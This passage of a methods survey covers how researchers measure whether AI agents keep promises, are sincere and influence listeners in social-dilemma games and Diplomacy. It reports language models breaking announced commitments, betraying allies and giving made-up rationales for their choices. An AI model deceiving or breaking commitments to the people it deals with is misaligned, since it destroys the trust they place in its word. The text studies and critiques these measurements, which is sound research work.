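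Threats can matter when one player is already taking advantage. In another pair that talked, one player took the squares for several rounds in a row because he picked first. His partner wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation would work, then tried it in round 6, which left neither with a valid set. The first player gave up the squares in round 7, and they alternated from then on. Silent retaliation might have worked too, but the first player would have had to guess what it was for. People who played the robot had phrases for proposing, approving and complaining, but Whiting and colleagues mention none for threatening.

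A restricted menu can include all of these. S# had phrases for expectations, threats and forgiveness, which together amount to a conditional promise. The loss depends on which phrases the designer leaves out, and an experiment can measure it. One group could have a menu that only names actions, a second could add a condition, a third an explanation for mistakes and a fourth a threat. Whiting and colleagues did part of this by separating the robot's strategic phrases from its emotional ones, but the strategic phrases combined proposals with expectations, so their results do not show which of the two people needed.

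## Measuring whether messages are sincere

A player can mean a promise and later break it, or plan to break it and end up keeping it. The break rate counts only the first player as having done something wrong, although only the second was insincere. To find out how honest an agent is, a researcher has to separate three questions:

- Did the message match what the sender intended when sending it? If so, it was sincere.
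- Did the action match the message? The break rate measures how often it did not.
- Did the message predict the action? If so, it was informative, whether or not the listener made use of it.

### How the three measures come apart

The table compares five senders who each announce C or D in a two-action game and then act. Its last two columns show how often an observer who knows the sender's habits could correctly guess the action, before and after hearing the message.

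| Sender | Break rate | Correct guesses before the message | Correct guesses after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announces at random, does what it said** | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| **Announces at random, does the opposite** | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| **Announces at random, acts at random** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Always announces C, always plays D** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Always announces C, plays C 85% of the time** | 15% | 85% | 85% |

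The second sender breaks every promise, yet its messages are as informative as the first sender's. The third breaks half its promises, and its words have no connection to its actions. The last two have very different break rates, but their messages are equally useless because a sender that always makes the same announcement gives an observer nothing to learn from.

Counting how often someone can correctly guess an action from a message can miss a weak signal. Anwar and Georgalos's human pairs usually cooperated with or without a promise, so the best guess is cooperation either way, even though a promise might shift the odds slightly. Researchers should therefore report how often each action follows each kind of message.

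The table doesn't show whether any sender was sincere. A sender that always does the opposite of what it announces may be lying, or may have the labels reversed. To tell which, a researcher needs a record of what the sender intended when it sent the message. People can mark their own messages as true or false, and language models can write a private plan, which Shi and colleagues used to calculate their premeditation rate. A trained network can do neither, but a researcher can copy the game at the moment of the message, run the copy many times and count how often the agent does what it announced. Learned symbols like those of Cao and colleagues have no agreed meaning at the start, so researchers can directly ask only whether they predict the action.

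### Nine models with assigned promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026) measures whether models' actions matched their announcements in six one-round games, the same six that Shi and colleagues later used over ten rounds. The researchers gave a model the rules, told it what it had "publicly announced", summarised the other players' announcements, and asked for its actual action and brief reasoning. They paired every possible announcement by the model with every distinct situation the others' announcements could create, in groups of three, four and five. They ran each case five times and used the model's most common answer.

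| Model | Break rate | Breaks explained without acknowledging the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** (December 2025) | 68.2% | 42% |
| **GPT-5-mini** (August 2025) | 66.7% | 85% |
| **GPT-5** (August 2025) | 63.9% | 47% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** (December 2024) | 58.9% | 47% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** (September 2025) | 56.6% | 29% |
| **Qwen3-235B** (2025) | 56.6% | 21% |
| **GPT-5-nano** (August 2025) | 55.5% | 89% |
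| **DeepSeek-V3.2** (December 2025) | 54.0% | 56% |
| **Qwen3-30B** (2025) | 29.4% | 70% |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have since released newer models, which the study did not test. The last column comes from an analysis of the models' explanations, discussed below.

On average, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their assigned promises, somewhat less than the 66.7 per cent expected from an agent that ignores its own announcement and picks the action with the highest payoff given what the others have announced. The researchers paired each situation with every possible announcement, and this agent's action would match only one of them. It would therefore break 50 per cent of its promises in the three games with two actions and 83.3 per cent in the three games with six, which averages to 66.7 per cent. GPT-5-mini had exactly this break rate at every group size.

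Some models did worse than the baseline in certain games. In the El Farol Bar game with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced in all 14 cases, like the second sender in the first table. Half of these reversals lowered its payoff, assuming the others did what they had announced, so self-interest does not readily explain them.

### Who gains from a broken promise

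The researchers sorted broken promises into four classes by their effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group. For each class, they calculated an exploitation rate, the share of opportunities in which a model broke its promise in that way.

| Class | Agent's own payoff | Group outcome | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Rises | Does not worsen | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | Rises | Worsens | 38.4% |
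| **Altruistic** | Does not rise | Improves | 27.7% |
| **Sabotaging** | Does not rise | Does not improve | 19.3% |

A broken promise in the public goods game can be selfish. Suppose five players each promise to put all 5 of their tokens into the pool. If they do, the 25 tokens grow to 37.5 and each player earns 7.5. If one player gives 0 instead, the other 20 tokens grow to 30 and everyone receives 6. The player who broke the promise also keeps 5 tokens, for a total of 11 and a gain of 3.5. The other four lose 1.5 each, and the group total falls from 37.5 to 35.

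A broken promise can also help everyone. In the three-player fishing game, everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds 9. If one player has announced a catch of 2 and the other two have announced 4 each, keeping all three promises would bring the total to 10. If the first player catches 1 instead, it earns 1 and the others still earn 4 each. The study classifies this as a win-win lie, although few people would call it a lie.

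The study assigns all four classes on the assumption that the other players do what they announced. This assumption doesn't affect the selfish label in the public goods game, where giving less always increases a player's own payoff. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, if a player backs out when nobody else has announced that they will volunteer, the study classes this as sabotage. The researchers acknowledge that the player may instead have been trying to free-ride, expecting someone else to step in.

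The study interprets the gap between 72.9 and 38.4 per cent to mean that most models are more willing to break promises when nobody is hurt. The details do not support this interpretation, because a selfish option often exists alongside a win-win option that earns the player more. Suppose a player in Weakest Link has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 3. Keeping the promise earns it −1. Cutting its effort to 3 earns it 3 and harms nobody, while cutting to 2 earns it 2 and lowers the others' payoffs. A purely self-interested player therefore chooses 3, but the study counts this as passing up a selfish opportunity.

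The dinner bill and public goods games are a better test because every profitable broken promise in them harms the group. The published rates imply that the models took about 76 per cent of the selfish opportunities in the dinner game and 66 per cent in the public goods game, close to the average for win-win opportunities. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B took every selfish opportunity, but Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the public goods game.

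### Two objections to the study

The researchers assigned the models' announcements instead of letting the models make their own promises, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. But an assigned announcement doesn't express the model's own intention, so it can't be sincere or insincere. Some assignments are also promises a model might never make on its own, such as announcing that it will order an expensive dinner.

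Shi and colleagues' later experiment, in which models wrote their own announcements, suggests that assigned promises can understate or overstate how often models break promises they write themselves. In the dinner game, GPT-5 broke 50 per cent of its assigned promises, because it always ordered the expensive dish and half of its assigned announcements were expensive. GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of the promises it wrote itself, because it nearly always announced the cheap dish. In Weakest Link, however, GPT-5 broke 83 per cent of its assigned promises, while GPT-5.2 broke only 15 per cent of its own. The models and the number of rounds also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives little reason to use one rate as an estimate of the other.

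The second objection is that the models were instructed, in both the rules and the closing instruction of the prompt, to maximise their own outcome. A model that ignored its announcement was therefore following instructions. The prompt included nothing about the value of keeping promises, and in a one-round game a broken promise cannot affect later rounds.

This matters less if the question is how agents behave when their users tell them to get the best deal, which is a realistic instruction. Models also differed under identical prompts, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation, but those differences need not reflect honesty. Qwen3-30B had the lowest break rate by far, but it also passed up about 96 per cent of the win-win opportunities in Weakest Link, where keeping its promise often meant wasting effort. Its five answers were unanimous in only 22 per cent of cases, compared with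 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may have been less able to find the best action and so fallen back on the number in the prompt.

Two extra conditions would help resolve both objections. Researchers could leave out the sentence about the model's own announcement to see whether that sentence changes the model's choice. They could also replace the instruction to maximise with a neutral one, or with a statement that other players will rely on the announcement.

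### What models say about breaking promises

The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 (November 2025) to grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale:

1. The reasoning does not mention the announcement.
2. It mentions the announcement but does not acknowledge a change.
3. It acknowledges the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering".
4. It uses words such as "lie" or "betray".
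5. It discusses secrecy, the chance that others will deviate too, or game theory.

They conclude that most of the models usually break promises without expressing awareness of it. Across all models, 54 per cent of the explanations scored 1 or 2, but these scores made up more than half in only four of the nine models (last column of the earlier table). The conclusion holds for all nine only if neutral acknowledgements, which the scale calls implicit awareness, also count as unaware.

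A low score is also weak evidence that a model failed to notice the change. The models were told to keep their reasoning brief, and a model that treats its announcement as irrelevant may not mention it. High scores are doubtful too. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced a catch of 0 to encourage the others to catch more. The researchers had chosen that announcement, so the motive was made up, yet the example appears under the highest score for awareness.

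In another published example, Qwen3-30B's reasoning favored keeping its promise to catch nothing and gave 0 as the best choice, but the recorded action was 5. Either the model acted against its own reasoning, or the researchers paired the reasoning with the wrong action. Checking a sample of explanations against the recorded actions would show how common such mismatches are.

### Finding promises in conversation

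When agents converse freely, researchers have to identify the promises before they can score them. Much of the work on this problem uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory. They negotiate before each turn and then submit their orders simultaneously. No agreement is binding, and the orders record what everyone did. The game has only one winner, so it is not a pure social dilemma, but allies face a similar temptation to betray each other.

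Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises of Kimi K2 (July 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025 preview), Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025) and Qwen3 (2025). Each model played France in eight games. Newer Kimi and Gemini models have since come out, and these results do not cover them. The tracker used two copies of GPT-4o (2024) as judges:

1. The first judge read France's messages, identified promises and sorted them into four types.
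2. If it found several possible promises, the tracker kept the one the judge was most confident about.
3. The second judge compared that promise with France's orders for the same turn and decided whether France had kept it.

Overall break rates ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini to 51.2 per cent for Kimi. The table gives the rate for each type of promise, with that type's share of the model's promises in brackets.

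| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K2** | 49% (13%) | 30% (30%) | 62% (48%) | 72% (8%) |
| **Qwen3** | 34% (8%) | 25% (49%) | 62% (26%) | 74% (18%) |
| **Mistral Small** | 29% (28%) | 23% (32%) | 78% (5%) | 76% (35%) |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 19% (15%) | 10% (42%) | 60% (25%) | 66% (18%) |

How often a model breaks its promises depends partly on which kinds of promises it makes. Mistral broke about 46 per cent of its promises, a lower rate than Kimi's. But if Mistral had made the same mix of promises as Kimi and still broken each kind at its own rate, it would have broken about 55 per cent overall, more than Kimi did.

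Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom, and take this as a sign that the models are beginning to recognize the strategic downsides of commitments. Difficulty with writing correct orders is at least as plausible an explanation. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting an ally requires one particular order in the correct format. The standard prompt listed each model's legal moves, but the model had to work out for itself how to support other players' units. Models in the study often got support orders wrong, so many of these broken promises may have been ones they tried to keep.

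The tracker's accuracy is also uncertain. To check it, Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three settings of its randomness. The judgements agreed 84 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5, which means that agreement was halfway between the level expected by chance, here about 68 per cent, and 100 per cent. Even perfect agreement would only show that GPT-4o is consistent with itself. Testing its accuracy would require comparing its judgements with those of people who know the game.

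The same experiment could have measured sincerity. After each negotiation, every model wrote a private summary that included whether it intended to honour its agreements. The tracker compared only messages and orders, but including the summaries would separate promises the model had already decided to break from those it meant to keep. The instructions also warned models that they would not see the full negotiation when choosing their orders. A model that left a promise out of its summary could therefore have broken it by forgetting.

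### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

An older case shows how much the choice of measure matters. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that negotiates in English and plays Diplomacy better than most people. It had a reputation for cunning, and the Washington Post called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested that reputation in 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero.

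A trained parser turned each message into a structured description of the moves the sender had committed to. If a move was missing from the sender's final orders, the commitment counted as broken. By this measure, Cicero broke commitments in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other.

These rates are far lower than those of Duffy and colleagues, mainly because they are shares of all messages, including small talk, rather than of promises. Dividing by all messages also makes players who send more messages look more sincere. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, nearly twice as many as a person. Each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each person about 1.4, so by this measure they barely differ. The share of promises broken would be a better measure than either, but the study does not report it.

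The detector also makes mistakes. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it caught 20 of the 28 lies that experts identified and flagged 19 other messages, so about half of its flags were wrong. It wrongly flagged only 0.4 per cent of honest messages, but that is large compared with a measured lying rate of 0.76 per cent. If the detector makes the same kinds of errors with everyone, correcting for them gives about 0.5 per cent for Cicero and 1.6 per cent for people, which would widen the gap. But the parser tended to invent moves when someone replied with just "Sure" or "Yes, I agree", so whoever writes more such replies will look less honest.

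Players had the opposite impression, suspecting that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They knew that a computer was playing, which may have made them suspicious. Their suspicions were also unreliable, since only five of the 162 messages they doubted from other people were lies. How often listeners suspect lies is therefore not a usable measure of sincerity.

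People also labelled their own messages as they sent them, which comes closer to measuring sincerity. They marked as lies 273 of their messages to Cicero (5.3 per cent) and 45 of their messages to other people (2.0 per cent). These labels hardly overlapped with outside judgements. In a sample of 1,611 messages, senders marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, but they agreed on only three.

Some of the mismatch is consistent with people changing their minds. In one exchange, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its reply as true, and then moved into Burgundy. France broke its promise but may have been sincere when it made it, although it might also have mislabelled the reply.

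Sincerity is easier to define for Cicero because it writes its messages from a set of moves it plans at the time. Researchers could compare each message with the logged plan, but Wongkamjan and colleagues used the plans to study persuasion instead. Their results therefore show that Cicero broke detectable commitments less often per message than people did, but not whether it was sincere.

### Promises that are hard to score

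Many insincere messages contain no promise that orders could confirm or refute. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 12 earlier games between human players, in which senders had marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies. Only 286 of these, about a third, concerned deceptive moves. Others included false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information, most of which a tracker that compares messages with orders will miss.

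Asking a language model to look for deception more generally can produce far too many accusations. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) the message, the state of the board and the sender's likely orders, it labeled nearly half of the messages deceptive. Only 80 of the 1,000 messages in their test set were lies. A model that flagged 500 messages would be wrong about at least 420 of them, even if it caught every lie.

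Their own detector looks for offers that seem too good to be true. It uses Cicero's estimates of future rewards to calculate what the listener would gain if the offer were genuine, what the listener would lose if it were a trick, and what the sender would gain from the trick. A classifier combines these values with the wording of the message. About 95 per cent of the messages it flagged were lies, although that figure does not measure how many lies it missed. The method is similar to asking, as Farrell and Rabin do, why a speaker would want to be believed, but a speaker with an incentive to deceive may still be honest.

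Researchers need to decide how to treat vague promises before they begin the analysis. In one of the 2024 games, Italy told Turkey that it was open to working together against Austria, provided Turkey didn't build too many fleets. Nobody could say which orders would break that promise. If a judge has to label every such message "kept" or "broken", the results depend on the judge's guess, so it is better to report these messages as a separate category. Duffy and colleagues instead prompted their first judge to consider phrases such as "Let's" and "We should", which may be suggestions the other player never accepted.

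A judge assessing a conditional promise must first establish whether the condition was met. Suppose an agent makes 100 such promises, the condition is met in 40 cases, and the agent does what it promised in 30 of those and in none of the other 70 cases. It broke 10 of the 40 promises whose condition was met, a break rate of 25 per cent. Counting the 60 promises with unmet conditions as kept would lower the rate to 10 per cent, and counting them as broken would raise it to 70. In Duffy and colleagues' tracker, the second judge is not prompted to check whether the condition was met. Wongkamjan and colleagues' parser made a related error in 2024, when it treated a conditional remark by Italy as a commitment to move to Serbia and then flagged Italy for not going there.

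Promises can also take several turns to fulfil or break. In one of Duffy and colleagues' games, Kimi K2 offered Italy peace in autumn 1906 in return for withdrawing its armies. Italy complied, but Kimi invaded in spring 1908. A tracker that checks only the orders from the turn of the promise cannot detect this betrayal, and it might count "I'll support you next year" as broken immediately. The 2024 detector looked back only one message, so it missed agreements that players built up over a longer conversation.

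A promise that takes many steps to keep, such as one to clean the river in Cleanup, needs a deadline, and researchers should score it only when the deadline arrives. If the game ends first, they should count the promise as neither kept nor broken.

### A procedure for reporting sincerity

A study can avoid most of these problems by planning its measurements in advance:

1. **Define a promise before collecting data.** Specify what counts as one, when it comes due and how close the action must be. Decide whether giving more than promised counts as a break.
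2. **Record the intention with the message.** Ask people to label their messages, ask language models for a private plan in some of the games, or run copies of a trained agent forward.
3. **Check the judge against people.** Have at least two people who know the game label a sample, including messages the judge did not flag. Report how many flags were right and how many broken promises the judge missed, separately for each kind of player.
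4. **Publish the counts.** Give the number of messages, promises, promises that came due and promises broken, by type. List vague promises, unmet conditions and unfinished promises separately, along with failed attempts such as invalid orders.
5. **Calculate a baseline.** With fixed announcements, work out the break rate of an agent that ignores its own announcement. With free text, score each promise against the same player's orders from other turns where it could have carried out the promise. If promises of neutrality appear "kept" 80 per cent of the time under this shuffle, a true rate of 85 per cent means little.
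6. **Report all three measures.** Show how many sincere and insincere promises the agent kept and broke, and how often each action followed each kind of message.
7. **Treat the game as the unit of evidence.** Messages from the same game share opponents and events, so a hundred promises from eight games are not a hundred independent observations. Calculate margins of error from the variation between games.

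Researchers who have only the agents' announcements and actions can still report how often the two didn't match and how well the announcements predicted the actions. They should describe the mismatches as broken promises rather than lies.

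## Testing whether a message changed the listener's behaviour

A listener may read a sincere promise and then do what it would have done anyway. Most studies test whether messages matter by comparing players who can send them with players who cannot. Anwar and Georgalos, for example, measured a gain of 35 points with GPT-5.2. Such a gain shows that allowing messages changed something, but not that any player acted on what it read.

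Writing a message may change the writer's behaviour. In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) used a trust game in which the second player could write to the first, but half the time the first player received an empty sheet instead. Even when the message never arrived, players who had written a promise were more likely to be trustworthy than those who had not. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that a promise commits its writer whether or not it affects the reader. The follow-up, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, added a treatment in which players could write but not promise, and they behaved no worse on average. Trustworthy people may simply have been more likely to promise, in which case the promise changed neither player's behaviour.

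A language model may also respond to any extra text in its prompt, as Mistral Large apparently did to random numbers in the experiment by Buscemi and colleagues. In a repeated game, earlier rounds can also produce a misleading correlation between messages and cooperation. After three rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent will probably send a friendly message and its partner will probably cooperate again, even if the partner never reads the message.

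### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than a blank message would. The informative messages in the previous section are an example of positive signalling. Data on a sender's messages and actions alone cannot establish positive listening.

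To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, replace the message with each possible alternative and record how the listener's action probabilities change. The result is the causal influence of communication:

sum over messages m and actions a of p(m) × p(a|m) × log[p(a|m)/p(a)].

Here p(m) is the probability that the sender sends message m, p(a|m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after that message, and p(a) is the listener's probability of taking action a averaged over all messages. Suppose a sender says "C" or "D" equally often, and the listener cooperates 90 per cent of the time after "C" and 30 per cent after "D". The listener cooperates 60 per cent of the time overall, and the influence is 0.30 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The influence would be 0 if the listener ignored the message and 1 if it always took the action the message named.

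Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on one-round games with newly drawn payoffs each time. Each agent's messages predicted its own next action, with a score of 0.20 in games with two actions, where 0 means no relation. The researchers then trained other pairs in which each agent received a random symbol instead of its partner's message. These symbols carried no information, but the senders' messages predicted their actions equally well (0.20), and the agents earned nearly the same reward.

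This happened because the same network layers fed both the action and the message, so whatever distinguished one action from another also distinguished one message from another. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.03. The agents had little use for the messages anyway, since they could see both players' payoffs and predict the partner's action about as well from those. Changing the message had almost no effect on the listener in 89 per cent of the two-action games and 99.9 per cent of the eight-action games.

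When the payoffs stayed fixed, as in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on defection and their messages did not even carry information, which is the babbling equilibrium again.

Measuring the correlation between one agent's messages and the other's actions can also miss real listening. If payoffs change from game to game, the best response to an accurate announcement is sometimes the listener's first action and sometimes its second. A listener that trusts the announcements can then take actions that show no relation to the messages when averaged over many games, even though each action depended on a message. The influence measure avoids this because it makes the comparison within each game before averaging.

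Lowe and colleagues recommend training the agents from scratch both with and without a communication channel. Deleting the messages from a trained system is not a safe substitute, because neural networks can fail on unfamiliar input. A drop in reward may mean only that the agents had not encountered a blank channel during training.

### Rewarding agents for being heard

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) turned the same kind of comparison into a training signal. The sender receives a reward based on how much the listener's action probabilities differ from what they would have been had it sent something else. In the example above, the sender would receive 0.33 bits for "C" and 0.27 bits for "D".

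Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in Cleanup and in Harvest, where agents share a limited supply of apples. At each step, every agent sent one symbol, which the others saw at the next step. The influence reward trained only the part of the network that chose symbols, while the part that chose actions was trained only on the reward from apples. They argue that a listener would therefore change its action only if the message helped it earn more.

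Agents rewarded for influence learned faster and, for most of training, collected more as a group than agents with the same channel but no such reward. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the message policy no reward for apples. Even so, messages rarely changed what listeners did, and influence exceeded its own average in fewer than one in ten time steps.

Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by others also earned higher rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages carried useful information. This evidence is weaker than the test by replacement, because a training run that goes well may produce both high rewards and listeners that respond to messages.

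Influence can also reduce cooperation. A speaker gets the same reward for scaring a listener into defecting as for persuading it to help, if the change in behaviour is equally large. Jaques and colleagues expected lying not to benefit speakers, since a deceptive speaker would lose its influence over time, but noted that this might not hold when agents meet only once.

The method controls for shared history by holding fixed both the listener's current view and the contents of its memory when computing what it would have done otherwise. Earlier events therefore cannot account for the difference in its behaviour. A study of language models can do the same by keeping the whole prompt constant except for the message.

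### Steadier play is not the same as cooperation

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a large comparison of games with and without messages, along with several tests by replacement. The study used four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2 9B (June 2024), Qwen 2.5 7B (September 2024), Falcon 3 7B (December 2024) and Granite 3.3 8B (April 2025). It did not cover the newer models their makers have since released.

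Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, stag hunt or harmony game without knowing when the game would end. The instructions presented each game in one of six ways: as a neutral interaction, a business rivalry, a negotiation over environmental policy, a friendship, a team project or a matter of international relations. The study ran 100 pairs in every combination, with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs. In the message condition, each agent wrote one short sentence before each round, and neither saw the other's sentence until both had finished.

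The main outcome was switching, the share of rounds after the first in which an agent changed its action. Switching fell from 63.8 per cent without messages to 18.9 per cent with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 showed significantly less switching with messages and five showed significantly more, all five in the friendship or team framing.

Switching measures stability, not cooperation. The table shows this for four pairs in the study's prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0.

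| What both agents do | Switching | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |
| **Always defect** | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| **Alternate in step** | 100% | 50% | 2.0 |
| **Alternate out of step** | 100% | 0% | 2.5 |

A fall in switching could therefore mean that agents had settled into permanent defection. In this study, they mostly settled on action A, the cooperative one. Across the four games, the share of rounds in which both chose A rose by 26 to 30 points, and the average payoff rose by 0.40 to 1.04 points per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation went from 42 to 72 per cent, though the models differed greatly:

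| Prisoner's dilemma, without → with messages | Switching | Cooperation | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5** | 85% → 13% | 44% → 91% | 1.98 → 2.87 |
| **Granite 3.3** | 95% → 24% | 48% → 76% | 2.17 → 2.63 |
| **Gemma 2** | 44% → 22% | 72% → 82% | 2.58 → 2.72 |
| **Falcon 3** | 52% → 36% | 70% → 80% | 2.61 → 2.74 |

Qwen and Granite account for almost nine-tenths of the average fall in switching across all four games. Without messages, 92 per cent of Qwen's agents and 83 per cent of Granite's switched at every opportunity. They did so even in Harmony, where defecting never raises an agent's payoff. This is very odd, because an agent that chooses at random, with the same odds each round, switches at most half the time.

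Retaliation cannot explain most of this alternation. Two tit-for-tat players who open with the same action never switch, and two who open differently alternate out of step, but in Harmony most of the pairs that alternated throughout did so in step.

Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer. If so, writing a message could break the loop because the model's last output is a sentence rather than the letter A or B. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they did not swap the labels or the order of the options. For Qwen and Granite, much of the main result may therefore come from correcting a quirk in how small models answer repeated questions.

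The two conditions also differed in their instructions. Agents that could talk read several extra paragraphs, which described messages as tools for influencing the partner and advised them to read the partner's messages critically. The instructions also told these agents not to disclose what they would do, so few of their sentences can have been explicit promises. The study is therefore evidence about talk in general more than about promise-keeping.

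### Replaying a decision with a different message

In a first follow-up, Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from games with messages and presented each one to the model again. They kept the instructions and the history of play, changed only the text just before the choice, and recorded the probability that the model would choose A.

From these probabilities they calculated expected switching. If an agent chooses A with probability p in one round and q in the next, the chance that its two actions differ is

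p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right measures how far the agent's preference moves between rounds, and the other two measure how undecided it is within each round. If an agent's probability of choosing one of the two actions goes from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, its expected switching rate is 82 per cent, 64 percentage points of which come from the change of preference. An agent whose probability stays at 50 per cent switches half the time through indecision alone.

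The next table shows by how many points each kind of text reduced expected switching, compared with deleting the current message. Negative numbers mean that expected switching increased, so play was less stable.

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner's message** | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| **Agent's own message, labelled as the partner's** | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
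| **Partner's message, labelled as the agent's own** | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| **Agent's own message** | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| **Irrelevant text** | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| **Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's** | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |
| **No message** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The irrelevant text consisted of four statements such as "The sky is blue." It steadied Falcon's behaviour as much as a real message did, so comparing real messages only with silence would have been misleading for that model.

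Qwen responded more to its partner's message than to irrelevant text. The partner's message produced a 12.9-point change, with 4.2 points from a steadier preference and 8.7 from less indecision. The corresponding figures for irrelevant text were 1.0 and 6.4, so most of the gain in decisiveness did not depend on strategic content. Qwen also reacted just as strongly when the researchers showed it its own message under its partner's name. This may be because two copies of one model write similar messages, but the result gives no sign that Qwen was using information only its partner had.

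The measured effect of messages depends heavily on the baseline. Irrelevant text under the partner's name made all four models less stable. Real messages helped every model by 5 to 21 points compared with irrelevant text, but Gemma and Granite gained nothing compared with no message.

Granite is the most puzzling case, because messages cut its switching by 74 points over whole games, yet the latest message had little effect. Lorè and colleagues propose that earlier messages, the agent's own writing or the accumulated history caused the reduction. The replay could not detect any of these effects, because it deleted only the current message and kept the earlier conversation. That conversation also came from games that were already stable.

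These figures don't show whether a message made cooperation more likely. Expected switching is as low for an agent that reliably defects as for one that reliably cooperates. The researchers recorded the probability of choosing A in every condition, so the same data could be used to test the effect of messages on cooperation.

### The same words after different histories

The second follow-up gives the clearest evidence that messages changed the listener's behaviour. Lorè and colleagues rewrote the previous round so that the agent had chosen A and its partner had chosen either A or B. They then inserted a message in which the partner said it intended either to pursue "the mutually beneficial outcome" or to prioritise its own score. Because the researchers set both the history and the message, the difference between conditions could not come from the sender's habits or earlier play.

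The table gives expected switching after the selfish message minus expected switching after the cooperative one, in percentage points.

| | Partner had just chosen A | Partner had just chosen B |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen** | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| **Falcon** | +39.8 | −0.8 |
| **Gemma** | +11.9 | −24.3 |
| **Granite** | +19.9 | −12.7 |

When a partner had chosen A, a selfish message made every model's behaviour less steady than a cooperative one did. The reverse was true when the partner had chosen B, though only barely for Falcon. A natural interpretation is that agents become less steady when a message contradicts what the partner did. Lorè and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because A and B do not mean the same thing in all four games.

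Averaging over the two histories would hide most of this. The average difference would be −0.2 points for Qwen and +3.6 for Granite, so it could look as if neither model responded to the message.

Falcon's results show why one test is not enough. Its partners' real messages affected its behaviour no more than irrelevant text did. Yet after a cooperative round, changing a message from cooperative to selfish shifted its expected switching by 40 points. Falcon can evidently respond to content, but the messages its partners sent may have varied too little to affect its behaviour.

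### Intervening inside the network

A third follow-up looked for the part of the model that this behaviour depends on. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lorè and colleagues averaged the activations after cooperative messages, subtracted the average after selfish ones, and treated the difference as a direction. For each kind of message, the partner had last played A in half of the prompts and B in the other half, so the partner's last move could not account for the difference. They did this only for Qwen and Falcon, which both have 28 layers.

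Adding the direction to prompts without a message pushed both models towards A from about layer 18 onwards, and did so more strongly than a random direction of equal size. The researchers then had the models play whole games with messages while removing the direction from the activations at every choice of action. Qwen's switching rose from 6 to 70 per cent when the direction was removed at layer 22, and Falcon's rose by 58 percentage points when it was removed at layer 20. Qwen still chose confidently, but it alternated much as it had without messages.

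This shows that steady play depends on something in the later layers, but it does not show that messages act through it. The researchers did not try removing a random direction, which might have done similar damage. The cooperative message also favours action A, so the direction may represent a leaning towards A and have little to do with what the partner wrote.

### A minimum set of controls

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, show that an overall effect close to zero can mislead. Using Qwen3-4B (April 2025), they had one agent pass its internal activations to another that was solving school mathematics problems. Messages about the right problem lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, while messages about a different problem lowered it by 6.2 points. The 5.2-point difference shows that the listener was using the content, even though the presence of a message in itself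 lowered accuracy.

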